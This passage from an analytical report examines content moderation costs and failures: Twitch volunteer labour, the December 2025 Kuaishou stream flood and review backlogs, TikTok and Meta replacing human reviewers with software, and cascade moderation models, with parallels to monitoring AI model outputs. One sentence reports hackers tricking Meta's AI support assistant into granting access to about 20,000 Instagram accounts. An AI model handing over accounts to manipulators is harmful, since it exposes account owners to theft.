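In 2020 channel moderators removed 47.4 million messages by hand, while AutoMod and lists of blocked words removed 160 million, according to GameDaily's *Twitch releases transparency report outlining policy enforcement*. Streamers and their moderators also issued 6.2 million bans and 7.7 million temporary bans. At five seconds each, the manual removals alone would take about 66,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 33 people.

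That figure leaves out most of the work, because moderators have to watch the chat to find the messages. Two moderators who each watch 20 hours of streaming a week spend 2,080 hours a year on one channel. At $20 an hour, their time would cost $41,600.

*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit's moderators, cites an estimate that volunteer moderation is worth at least $3.4 million a year to the site, or 2.8% of its 2019 revenue. The same amount would pay for the moderators of only about 80 Twitch channels like the one above. The comparison is rough, but live moderation does need more hours, because somebody has to be there throughout the broadcast, whereas a Reddit post can wait until a volunteer has time.

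Besides removing messages, moderators welcome new members, explain the rules and settle arguments, and the number of arguments can lead to burnout, according to *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025). The paper adds that Twitch, Discord and Reddit "arguably could not exist without these volunteers", who may be as young as 13. Twitch moderators often work in teams led by the streamer, and *Coordination and Collaboration* (2022) examines these teams.

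Twitch has given these teams more of a hierarchy. GamesBeat's *Twitch kicks off TwitchCon San Diego with flurry of announcements* reported in 2025 that Twitch planned to let lead moderators appoint other moderators and change a channel's settings. A year later, Twitch announced an apprentice role for simple tasks such as temporarily silencing someone (Bussey, 2026, *Twitchcon 2026 Recap, Streamer Award Winners, YouTube Hype + GTA VI Streaming Opportunities*). Both roles make it easier to organize more volunteers.

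This arrangement weakens Twitch's incentive to reduce false alarms, because Twitch pays for the software but an unpaid moderator usually reviews the messages it holds. AutoMod held 9% of SBIC's harmless posts. At that rate, the busy channel described earlier would need nine moderators doing nothing but reviewing held messages, though ordinary chat probably causes fewer false alarms. Twitch still has some reason to reduce them, since frustrated streamers and viewers can leave.

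An AI company can't rely on volunteers the way Twitch does. People moderate a Twitch channel because they care about the streamer or the community, and they can do it while watching. A private conversation with a model has no community to look after, and most users would object to a stranger reading it. A chatbot that answers in a public Discord channel is an exception, because the channel's moderators can see what it writes. The company has to pay for every review of a private conversation, whether a person or another model does it, so false alarms add to its costs.

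## Kuaishou: a flood of illegal streams in December 2025

Kuaishou is a Chinese app for short videos and live streams, with about 416 million daily users in late 2025. On the night of December 22, 2025, thousands of accounts began broadcasting pornography and violence on it at about the same time. Kuaishou banned some of them, but new ones took their place, and after roughly two hours the company shut down live streaming for everyone. There were too many illegal streams for users to easily avoid or for Kuaishou to remove one by one, whereas in Christchurch and Buffalo the difficulty was finding one stream among many harmless ones.

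### The night of December 22

The streams appeared at around 10 p.m. *Has Kuaishou gone mad?* (Ng, 2025) relays Chinese media reports and users' posts from that night. Kuaishou banned some accounts quickly, but the material kept coming from new ones, and some streams reportedly drew tens of thousands of viewers. One user wrote that reporting the content was "useless". Others recorded their screens and sent the clips to friends on WeChat, so copies survived the removals, as they had after Buffalo.

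The flood lasted about 90 minutes. Around midnight, Kuaishou closed the whole live section, including legitimate streams. Service began to return at about 2 a.m., according to *Kuaishou's Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit Content* (Lv, 2025).

Kuaishou itself said little about the attack. In its *Voluntary Announcement* (2025), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange, the company blamed "cyberthreat actors" and said it had started its emergency plan immediately and gone to the police. The announcement does not give the number of accounts involved or mention AI.

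The best-known figure, about 17,000 automated accounts, comes from Qi-Anxin, a Chinese security firm that tracked the attack (Li, 2025, *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses*). Qi-Anxin also said that the attack had compromised user data, which Kuaishou did not mention in its announcement. Wang Liejun, an expert at the firm, wrote that the attackers had posted dozens of illegal items per second, far more than human moderators could handle. If 17,000 accounts had posted once each over 90 minutes, they would have averaged only about three posts per second, so Wang was probably describing bursts, or accounts that posted repeatedly.

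The evidence that the attackers used AI is weak. Li's article calls the attack AI-powered, but Lv reports that Wang spoke of automation, and Kuaishou said the videos were prerecorded. Francis Fong, honorary president of a Hong Kong technology association, thought the streams probably showed AI-generated faces or looped recordings, but he was speculating as an outsider. A script can start thousands of broadcasts of stored video without a language model. Nobody had claimed responsibility three days later, when NBC Palm Springs published *China’s TikTok Rival Kuaishou Hit by Cyberattack That Flooded Platform With Porn*.

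### How a backlog grows

When items arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the backlog grows every minute by the difference. Each new item also waits longer, because the wait equals the backlog divided by the number of items reviewers finish per minute.

Suppose 17,000 illegal streams start at once, and 500 reviewers each take one minute per stream. Even if no more start, the last stream stays up for 34 minutes and the average one for about 17. In 17 minutes, a stream with 20,000 viewers would cause 340,000 viewer-minutes of exposure. The 500 reviewers are an assumption. Kuaishou's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions more than 6,000 people who took training in content review that year, but only some of them would be on duty late on a Monday evening.

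New streams kept arriving that night. If the attackers replace every stream as soon as a reviewer removes it, 17,000 stay live however long the reviewers work. In the example, that takes about eight new streams per second, fewer than the dozens of items Wang described.

A company that plans for its average load will not anticipate this backlog. Suppose the 500 reviewers can handle 500 items a minute and normally receive 400, around the clock. The attack adds 17,000 items, which raises the day's total by 3%, from 576,000 to 593,000, and the average to 412 a minute, still well below the reviewers' capacity. But if all 17,000 arrive at 10 p.m., the next item waits 34 minutes. The backlog takes 170 minutes to clear, because ordinary items keep arriving and the reviewers can handle only 100 extra items a minute.

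Even if the 17,000 streams arrived evenly over 90 minutes, the backlog would reach 8,000 by 11:30 p.m., and a new item would wait 16 minutes. Unless the platform sorts the queue, a report of someone threatening suicide could wait that long. Sorting by audience size would also help against the attack. If 1,000 of the illegal streams had nearly all the viewers, the 500 reviewers could remove those in two minutes.

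But overload may not fully explain the failure. Software recognizes pornography far more easily than real shootings, and checking images is affordable. At AWS's price of $0.001 per image, checking one image from each of the 17,000 streams costs $17, and checking one per second from every stream for 90 minutes costs about $92,000. Kuaishou already combined automatic and human review, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content* (2025). Perhaps the software missed the streams, or flagged them and waited for a person, or could not carry out the bans. The regulator later found that Kuaishou had been slow to fix weaknesses in its systems, which suggests that more reviewers alone would not have been enough.

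### Ways to handle a surge

The table compares four remedies for 17,000 illegal streams that try to start at once. It assumes that 100,000 harmless streams are live and that the reviewers have no other work. The software in the third row has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Remedy | Effect on the illegal streams | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 8,500 reviewers on duty instead of 500 | The last one ends after 2 minutes | 8,000 people with nothing to do on an ordinary night |
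| Let new accounts start no more than 500 streams a minute in total, and review each one | Each lasts about 1 minute | Harmless newcomers have to wait |
| Let software pause every stream it flags | 15,300 stop at once; reviewers need about 3 minutes for the other 1,700 | 1,000 harmless streams pause too |
| Shut down live streaming | All stop at once | 100,000 harmless streams stop too |

Spare reviewers are the most expensive remedy because the company pays them every night for an attack that may come once in several years. Spare computers cost less, since a company can rent them by the hour or take them from work that can wait. It can also move reviewers from recorded video to live streams, if they are trained for it.

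A limit on new accounts suits this attack because Li reports that a huge number of newly registered accounts started broadcasting at the same time. Reviewers still need 34 minutes to get through 17,000 streams, but most of the illegal streams are waiting to start during that time, so viewers don't see them. Fong goes further and recommends restricting every new account until its behaviour looks normal. That would burden newcomers all year, as YouTube's minimum number of subscribers does, whereas a limit that applies only during a surge affects them for an hour or two. Neither measure stops attackers who use old or stolen accounts.

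Letting software act alone makes much more sense during an attack than on an ordinary night, because far more of the streams are illegal. If 10 of the streams on an ordinary night are illegal, the software in the table correctly pauses 9 of them and wrongly pauses 1,000 harmless ones. During the attack it still wrongly pauses 1,000 streams, but it stops 15,300 illegal ones, so 94% of its alarms are correct. A platform could therefore require a person to confirm each alarm in normal times and drop that requirement when alarms rise far above their usual level. This works only if the software recognizes the illegal material, and Kuaishou's software may not have recognized it.

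A platform can shut down its whole service without detecting which streams are illegal, so a shutdown works even when the company doesn't yet understand what has gone wrong. It is a last resort because it also cuts off every legitimate streamer and viewer. Kuaishou took about two hours to shut its service down. Peng Gen, who runs a security company in Beijing, called the emergency response slow and attributed this to management shortcomings, Caixin Global reports. A platform can save time by deciding in advance what would trigger a shutdown, for example a wait of more than ten minutes for review. It can also start by blocking only new streams, though any illegal streams already on the air would continue.

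### What the attack cost Kuaishou

The interruption in service was the smallest cost. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports live-streaming revenue of 9,655 million yuan for the last quarter, or about 105 million a day. At that average rate, the two hours between the shutdown and when service began to return were worth about 9 million yuan, a little over $1 million. The loss may have been larger, because service returned gradually and merchants also sell goods through live streams.

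Kuaishou's shares fell by as much as 6% the next day, to HK$62.70, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s Kuaishou Shares Fall to Near Five-Week Low After Livestreaming Cyberattack* (2025). They closed 3.5% down. The price soon recovered, and when Kuaishou bought back some of its shares in January, it paid at least HK$75.85 each. By March the price was below HK$47, but the attack is unlikely to have caused that fall, since the shares had already fully recovered.

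On February 6, 2026, Beijing's internet regulator fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan, about $17 million. *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026) reports the regulator's finding that the company had neither fixed its security weaknesses promptly nor acted immediately to stop the illegal content. In December Kuaishou had said it started its emergency plan immediately. It now admitted it had not responded fast enough, according to Reuters' *China fines Kuaishou over 17 million for failure to curb offensive content*, and Cao adds that it acknowledged shortcomings in its emergency alerts. Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026) counts this as the company's third penalty in six months.

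The fine is less than 0.1% of Kuaishou's revenue for 2025, but it equals about 27 hours of live-streaming revenue. At that rate, closing the live section an hour earlier would have cost about 4 million yuan. Kuaishou could have done this more than two dozen times, mostly on false alarms, and lost no more than the amount of the fine. An earlier shutdown might not have prevented the fine, however, because the regulator also objected to the unfixed weaknesses.

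The regulator also ordered Kuaishou to correct the problems, deal with the offending accounts and hold the responsible staff accountable, according to Guo's *Kuaishou fined US$16.5 million over pornographic livestreaming* (2026). These orders applied existing law to one company. China tightened its Cybersecurity Law from January 1, 2026, but legislators had adopted the changes in October 2025, before the attack, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement*.

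Kuaishou may have lost much more than the fine by moderating streams more strictly after the attack, but this is unproven. Kuaishou (2026) reported that live-streaming revenue fell 13.5% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, a drop of about 1.3 billion yuan, or eleven times the fine. The company attributed the fall to its efforts to build a "rich and healthy" live-streaming ecosystem, but it had used almost the same words to explain the rise in 2025.

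### Surges at an AI company

AI companies can face automated surges too. A script can send a model thousands of harmful requests a minute, and AI agents can create a backlog for reviewers even without an attacker. A company that has only enough monitoring capacity for an average day would fall behind during such a surge, as Kuaishou did.

The AI company has one great advantage over Kuaishou. All the text comes from its own computers, so the volume can't exceed what its chips can generate. Kuaishou's streams came from other people's devices, so their number could grow without any new spending by Kuaishou. If the first-stage monitor needs 2% as much computation as the model, the AI company can reserve that amount for its busiest hour and know that the monitor will keep up.

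The later stages of a cascade are harder to plan for, because their workload depends on how much of the text looks suspicious. The example cascade described earlier had a compute overhead of 1.75% when the first stage escalated 5% of items. If an attack raises the escalation rate to 30%, the overhead becomes 0.5% + 30% × 25% = 8%, even if the model writes no more text. A company that had reserved only 1.75% would build up a backlog at the second stage.

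The company could then slow the model down, or hold the suspicious answers until the second stage catches up, since a short delay rarely spoils a written answer. Slowing everyone down would still let an attacker degrade the service for ordinary customers, so it would do better to limit the accounts that send the most suspicious requests. None of this helps with a model whose weights the developer has published, because other people can run it on their own computers.

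## TikTok and Meta: moving review from people to machines

TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have given software much of the work that paid reviewers used to do. In the second quarter of 2026, software made 97% of TikTok's video removals, up from 87% two quarters earlier. Meta says its newest systems make fewer mistakes than people, while some of its employees describe wrongful removals and too few colleagues to correct them. Automation makes each decision much cheaper, but a wrong decision still takes up the user's time, and a reviewer's time if a person hears the appeal.

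### TikTok's removals by quarter

TikTok publishes enforcement figures every quarter. The table combines figures for late 2025 and early 2026 from IT-Online, a South African technology site, with newer ones from allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The fourth column is calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by software | Removed in other ways | Videos reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
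| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87%) | 22.7 million | 8.4 million |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (97%) | 6.0 million | 8.8 million |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million (97%) | 5.0 million | 6.3 million |

Removals that needed a person fell by 78% in two quarters, while total removals rose by 7%. The reviewers' workload probably fell by less, because they also handle appeals and look at videos they leave up. The share of automated removals jumped ten percentage points in one quarter, so TikTok may also have changed what it counts as automated.

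The 2026 totals may not cover the same countries as the older ones, because a separate joint venture took over TikTok in the United States on January 22, 2026, and now publishes its own enforcement data (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*).

Automatic removal isn't always fast. Of the videos TikTok removed in the second quarter, it took down 92.7% within 24 hours of posting and the other 7.3% later. People removed only 2.6%. Even if all of those took more than a day, software must have removed at least 4.7%, or nearly 9 million videos, after they had been up for over a day. TikTok also says that it removed 99.5% of the videos before any user reported them. That figure leaves out harmful videos that TikTok never removed, so it doesn't measure recall.

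TikTok suspended 32.2 million live sessions in the third quarter of 2025 and 42.8 million in the fourth, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). The fourth-quarter total is about 465,000 a day. If a person spent one minute confirming each suspension, TikTok would need 970 eight-hour shifts a day, which a company with thousands of safety staff could just about manage. But reviewers would also have to check the false alarms. If only one flagged stream in ten deserved suspension, TikTok would need 9,700 shifts a day.

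TikTok separately counts live sessions that break its rules for earning money from streams. It acted on 17.7 million of these in the fourth quarter of 2025, 58.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 47.2 million in the second. Many of these actions were only warnings, so they can't be used to continue the series on suspensions. Comparing the 42.8 million suspensions with the next quarter's 58.2 million monetization cases would show a rise that may not have happened. Neither IT-Online nor allAfrica gives a global number of suspensions for 2026.

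### Why restorations undercount mistakes

TikTok restored 3.75 million live sessions in the fourth quarter of 2025. Arab News gives this figure in the same sentence as the monetization penalties, so it isn't clear which kind of action TikTok reversed. The restorations equal 8.8% of the suspensions or 21% of the monetization cases. Neither percentage is an error rate, because TikTok usually reverses an action only if the user wins an appeal.

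Appeals don't always correct wrongful removals. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how TikTok's software removed a video in which a fact checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. Full Fact appealed, and TikTok rejected the appeal. TikTok reinstated the video and admitted a moderation error only after the charity had written about it publicly, and most users can't attract that kind of attention.

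Streamers have even less reason to appeal than people who post videos. People can still watch a restored video, but a live audience has left by the time an appeal succeeds. Suppose TikTok suspends 100 streams and 20 of them broke no rule. If half of those 20 streamers appeal and 80% of them win, TikTok restores 8 streams. Counting restorations would then give an error rate of 8%, when the true rate is 20%.

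The number of restored videos can fall while mistaken removals increase, if appealing becomes harder. TikTok restored 6.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, down from 8.8 million in the first. Its software may have improved, or fewer users may have appealed successfully.

Meta has a better method, which doesn't depend on appeals. It has people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. Sometimes two people label a post, and a third decides if they disagree. The labelers can still make mistakes, and the sample doesn't yet represent every kind of enforcement. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. If TikTok's precision matched Facebook's, TikTok would have wrongly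 removed about 17 million videos in the second quarter, nearly three times as many as it reinstated.

Meta also publishes a much smaller number. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Both numbers can be true because Meta removes only a small share of what people post. If it removes 1% of posts and 9% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.09% of posts. On a platform with 200 billion posts a quarter, that would be 180 million wrongful removals.

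An AI company would need Meta's method, because if it counted only complaints, it would conclude that its monitor was almost never wrong. When a monitor blocks a harmless question, the user will usually reword it or give up, and may have no way to appeal.

### A flagged stream that stayed up

On August 4, 2026, the celebrity blogger Perez Hilton harmed himself during a live stream on TikTok. Police went to his home in Miami (Sinkewicz, 2026, *TikTok says moderator error delayed removal of Perez Hilton's livestream*). TikTok's software had flagged the stream within minutes of its start and sent it to the American moderation team. TikTok blamed the delay that followed on "moderator error" (Ray, 2026, *TikTok Explains Delay in Removing Perez Hilton’s Self-Harm Livestream*).

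The software never detected the Christchurch attack, but here it detected the problem early and a person failed to act on it. A faster detector would have helped very little. Suppose software flags a stream after 2 minutes and a reviewer mistakenly leaves it up for another 10. Flagging it after 10 seconds instead would cut the total from 12 minutes to just over 10, while a correct decision one minute after the original flag would cut it to 3.

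The same is true of recall. If software flags 95% of dangerous streams and reviewers correctly stop 90% of those, raising the software's recall to 99% increases the share stopped from 85.5% to 89%. Halving the reviewers' errors instead increases it to 90%, and may cost less than improving a detector that is already good.

How to prevent such an error depends on what the moderator did wrong, which TikTok's phrase doesn't specify. If nobody made a decision in time, the software could pause any stream that has waited more than a minute for review. If the moderator wrongly approved the stream, a timer wouldn't help, but a second reviewer might have caught the mistake. A second review is practical for a rare and urgent category, since rechecking 1,000 approved streams a day at one minute each takes about 17 hours of work, or two shifts.

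Software that ended the stream automatically would have avoided the moderator's error. But Ray reports that several fans alerted the authorities, and viewers can't do that for a stream they never see. Facebook gave a similar reason for rejecting a broadcast delay in 2019. A platform that stops such streams automatically must therefore have someone who quickly contacts the emergency services and sends them to the right address.

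TikTok generally lets software remove content without human review only when the software is highly confident, as with nudity. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's Attorney General, says that people review less certain cases, appeals, and videos that become very popular. As software takes over the clear cases, the remaining reviewers handle more of the cases in which a mistake matters most.

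### Meta's replacement of reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for content review and more on AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms supplying Meta's reviewers, and says the new tools use large language models. Meta (2026) promised to deploy them over "the next few years", and only where they consistently did better than its existing methods.

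In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. For some types of content, Meta could reduce human review by more than 90%, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents this figure as a share of staff rather than of reviews. The reviews left to people may take longer, so a company that automates 90% of reviews could still need much more than 10% of its reviewers.

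Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs across the company in the spring of 2026, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included members of the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by the advocacy group APC. APC worries that countries where Meta already moderated poorly will suffer most. The 8,000 figure doesn't measure how many reviewers lost their jobs, since many reviewers worked for outside companies and most of Meta's own employees aren't reviewers.

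TikTok has made similar cuts. According to Full Fact, it has reportedly eliminated hundreds of trust and safety jobs in Britain over two years, along with entire moderation teams in Berlin and the Netherlands.

### Do the machines make fewer mistakes?

In November 2026, Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement from a *Guardian* report on complaints by Meta's employees.

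If the tests were fair, the improvement is real but modest. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts with Facebook's overall precision of 91%, so 910 removals are right and 90 are wrong. Software that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrong removals would make 1,001 right removals and 78 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 91% to about 93%.

Meta has published little about how it tested the systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Presumably these experts provide the correct answers, and Meta scores both the software and ordinary reviewers against them. The document gives no sample size, list of languages or separate results for appeals or unusual cases. It also doesn't say how much time the ordinary reviewers had. A reviewer who must decide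 in 30 seconds will make more mistakes than one who has five minutes, and a company could reduce those mistakes by giving reviewers more time, without any new software.

Meta's earlier examples showed much larger gains. In March it said that AI had caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and had found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. If the average gain is only about a tenth, the gains must be far smaller in many other areas. Scams suit software because the evidence is often spread across signals that look harmless separately, such as a login from a new place followed by a changed password. Jokes and political insults require a different kind of judgment.

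The employees' complaints to the *Guardian* concern this kind of judgment. They said the systems often misunderstand nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some teams have half or two thirds of their former staff, and one employee tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. These accounts come from a few insiders who may be unhappy about the job cuts, and they include no error rates.

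Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose 80% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in languages where the software makes 25% fewer mistakes than they do, and the other 20% were in languages where it makes 35% more. For every 100 human mistakes, the software would make 60 in the first group and 27 in the second. That is 13% fewer overall, but speakers of the second group of languages would get worse moderation than before. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate they are in each language. Meta could settle much of this dispute by publishing precision by language.

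Meta does have some evidence from outside its tests. It estimates that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. However, it had announced in March that it would start using AI to measure prevalence too, so part of the fall may come from the new measurement. An earlier change, in how Meta trained the reviewers who label the samples, had made prevalence of the same category on Instagram appear to rise in late 2025.

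Measuring with AI can also hide moderation errors. If the moderation model doesn't detect a new insult, it won't remove the posts that contain it. A similar model used to measure prevalence won't count those posts as violations either, so prevalence would look low. Meta therefore still needs people to label some of the samples, even if software makes every ordinary decision.

A faulty software update can also affect every review queue within minutes, whereas a badly trained reviewer makes mistakes in only one. The company then needs enough people to hear a sudden wave of appeals. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a short period.

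### Appeals to a machine

Meta says people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a mistaken ban only through more AI. Both could be true if many users never reach the final decision. One employee told the *Guardian* that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help.

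Automated support can also create new problems. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A support system that can restore accounts carries this risk. Stricter identity checks would stop more thieves, but they would also lock out more of the owners whom the software had wrongly banned.

### Reviewer numbers and safety spending

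Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to publish its current safety budget or number of content reviewers, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of revenue they spend on safety. TikTok says it has "thousands" of safety professionals, but these include people who write policies and build software. The best older figure for comparison is Facebook's 15,000 reviewers in 2019.

The *Financial Times* report says that replacing reviewers could save Meta billions of dollars a year, which implies that Meta was spending at least that much on review. A saving of $2 billion would equal about 0.8% of annual revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, for which Meta (2026) reported $60.8 billion. It would also pay for 40,000 reviewers at an assumed $50,000 each per year. Either Meta had far more reviewers than in 2019, or the estimate includes other costs, such as reviewing advertisements.

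Even $2 billion is small beside Meta's other spending. Its costs in that quarter were $15 billion higher than a year earlier, and the saving would offset about $0.5 billion of the increase. Meta could afford to keep its reviewers but is replacing them because it thinks software is cheaper and better, so the case for the change depends heavily on the error rates.

### Which costs fall and which move

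Automation lowers the cost of routine decisions most. A person who costs $28 an hour and decides one case a minute costs 47 cents per case. A language model that reads 2,000 tokens per case, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, costs 0.2 cents per case. With software, a platform can also add capacity in any language at short notice, which would help with a surge like the one at Kuaishou.

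Automation also spares reviewers some distressing work, which is a benefit even if the company saves no money. TikTok's moderators removed 60% fewer shocking and graphic videos over the course of 2024, as software took on more of them.

People still have to review appeals unless the company automates those too. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and a person spends one minute on each, for a total of 16,667 hours. Suppose also that 9% of the removals are wrong, and that a third of the users affected by those mistakes appeal, along with 5% of the users whose posts did break the rules. That makes 75,500 appeals, which take another 6,292 hours at five minutes each. Automating the removals saves nearly three quarters of the total time, as long as the software makes no more mistakes than people did.

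If each appeal takes the user ten minutes, users spend 12,583 hours on the 75,500 appeals, twice as long as the company does. This time appears in no budget, like the hours of Twitch's volunteer moderators. The platform could save its own 6,292 hours by letting software decide the appeals, but a similar model may repeat the original mistake. The 60,000 wronged users who never appeal lose their posts, and for someone who earns a living from a banned account, the loss can be far larger than the cost of a careful review.

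As software takes over the easy cases, specialists account for a larger share of the company's remaining spending on review. If 80 of every 100 cases are easy and take a person 30 seconds each, and the other 20 are hard and take five minutes each, the easy ones need 40 minutes in total and the hard ones 100. Software that handles all the easy cases would make 80% of the decisions but save only 29% of the reviewers' time. The average case that reaches a person would then take five minutes instead of 1.4, and may require someone who speaks the language or knows the local politics. If the company cuts its reviewers in proportion to the number of decisions it has automated, those who remain will have to rush the hard cases or let them wait.

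## Video platforms that send only suspicious clips to a large model

TikTok's engineers built a cascade in which a small model screens every video and sends about one in forty to a large model. This costs far less than running the large model on everything, and it catches violations that TikTok's older classifier missed. Its main weakness is that harmful videos the small model misses never reach the large one. Most published results on such systems come from the platforms' own engineers, who used private data that outsiders can't check.

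### What it would cost to check everything

A multimodal large language model can take in images or sound as well as text. It can use context to recognize subtle misinformation or suggestive imagery, which ordinary video classifiers often miss. But *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), by Wang, Shi and colleagues at TikTok, says that running one on every upload would be "prohibitively expensive".

The cost of checking every video depends heavily on the model. TikTok's system for finding copied videos scores every new video, about 2,800 a second or 240 million a day (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, *MatchLM2Lite*, 2026). Kuaishou's moderation model has 7 billion parameters and needs 48 consumer graphics cards to check 6.81 videos a second (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, *VLM as Policy*, 2025). At that rate, TikTok would need about 20,000 cards for its average load. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal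 Grounding* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters took 1.9 minutes per video on one H100, a data-center chip. If each chip handled one video at a time, TikTok would need 320,000 of them, which would cost $5.6 billion a year at an assumed $2 an hour per chip.

TikTok could probably afford the smaller model if it had to, but it could hardly afford the larger one. Live video adds to the cost because checking has to continue throughout the broadcast.

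In a live test, Kuaishou limited the model's work by using user reports as the first stage of a cascade. The model checked a video only after users had reported it more than five times. The rate at which users reported videos fell by 19% on one Kuaishou service and 24% on another.

### The router and the ranker

TikTok's cascade checks each new video, whether or not anyone has complained about it. The first stage, the router, turns the video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos. It compares this list with those of "seed" videos, which are known examples of harmful content. If the new video is close enough to a seed, the router passes it to the second stage, the ranker. Otherwise the cascade takes no further action.

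Moderators can pick seeds by hand, and software can find them by looking for clusters of similar new videos. Adding a seed requires no retraining, so the platform can respond quickly to a new kind of violation. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok can handle a new trend this way within one day instead of the usual five, at less than a fifth of the operating cost. The expensive part is training the embedding model beforehand to learn which videos count as similar. TikTok trained it on 430 million videos, more than half of them labelled, to place videos that break the same rule close together and harmless lookalikes further away.

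On three new trends, matching found over 95% of the violating videos, while TikTok's existing classifier found under 3%. The true recall may be lower, because the total may include only videos that at least one of the systems found. That would explain why, in one trend, the 138 videos that matching found and the 3 that the classifier found add up to exactly the total of 141.

The ranker is LLaVA, an open multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters in its language part. TikTok asks it whether a video breaks a certain rule, and it answers with a single token, yes or no. TikTok then computes a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

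Score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

A score is more useful than a bare answer because TikTok can choose the threshold at which it acts.

TikTok trained the ranker on 300,000 examples, divided equally among questions about images, descriptions of videos, and moderation decisions. This took about 20 hours on eight chips. Wang and colleagues measured the result with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100. The older classifier scored 36.8 and the trained ranker scored 61.3, a relative increase that the paper reports as 66.5%. Without this training, LLaVA scored 31.3, so the large model was no better than the older classifier until it had learned the platform's rules.

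In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the cascade took 41% more automatic actions, and precision also rose. The router sent only 2.5% of the videos to the large model. At that rate, if its large model ran as fast as Kuaishou's, TikTok would need about 500 graphics cards for the second stage instead of 20,000.

The paper reports that the system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the ranker on everything, which is hard to reconcile with the escalation rate. By the cascade formula, the ranker alone should use 2.5%, and the router adds to that. Perhaps the escalated videos were shorter than average, or the two figures cover different traffic. Either way, the saving is very large, provided that the router uses little computation.

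*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), from a university team, found a similar benefit with a different rule for escalation. Its first stage uses a probe and decides alone when it is confident that a video is harmful or harmless, sending only uncertain cases to the second stage. The first stage takes 0.04 seconds and the second takes 5.02. The average was 1.76 seconds per video, so roughly a third of the videos must have gone to the second stage. The two stages together were 76.7% accurate, the same as the second stage alone. Ordinary traffic contains far more obviously harmless videos than this test did, so a platform would probably need the second stage less often.

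SafeLens also gives the second stage the probe's scores and written descriptions of the frames. Human reviewers benefit from such information too. In *VideoModerator*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied reviewers of recorded shopping livestreams, who each checked more than 10,000 clips a day, or about one every three seconds in an eight-hour shift. When 80 of them received a timeline showing where software had detected risks, they worked 22% faster and their rate of missed violations fell by 81%. The study compared these reviewers with their own earlier work, so other changes may have contributed.

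### Live streams in 20-second clips

TikTok cuts each livestream into 20-second clips and runs two checks on every clip in parallel (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams*). One check uses a classifier to look for known violations. The paper's examples are mostly copyright cases, such as a channel showing a football match or film without the rights, so the results may not apply to violence.

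The other check is similarity matching, which searches a library of past violations for clips that look like the new one. Many harmless streams look alike because they share the same background or screen layout, so a second model compares the speech as well as the images. The system then looks for several matches in the same order as in the earlier stream, since a single match could be a coincidence. Matching adds about 22% to the classifier's coverage.

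The classifier takes 0.4 seconds per clip on average and matching takes 4 seconds. But the system can't check a whole clip until it ends, and by then a violation that started at a random moment has been visible for 10 seconds on average.

The classifier's recall depends on how many false alarms TikTok accepts. The last two columns show what would happen with 1,000 violating clips.

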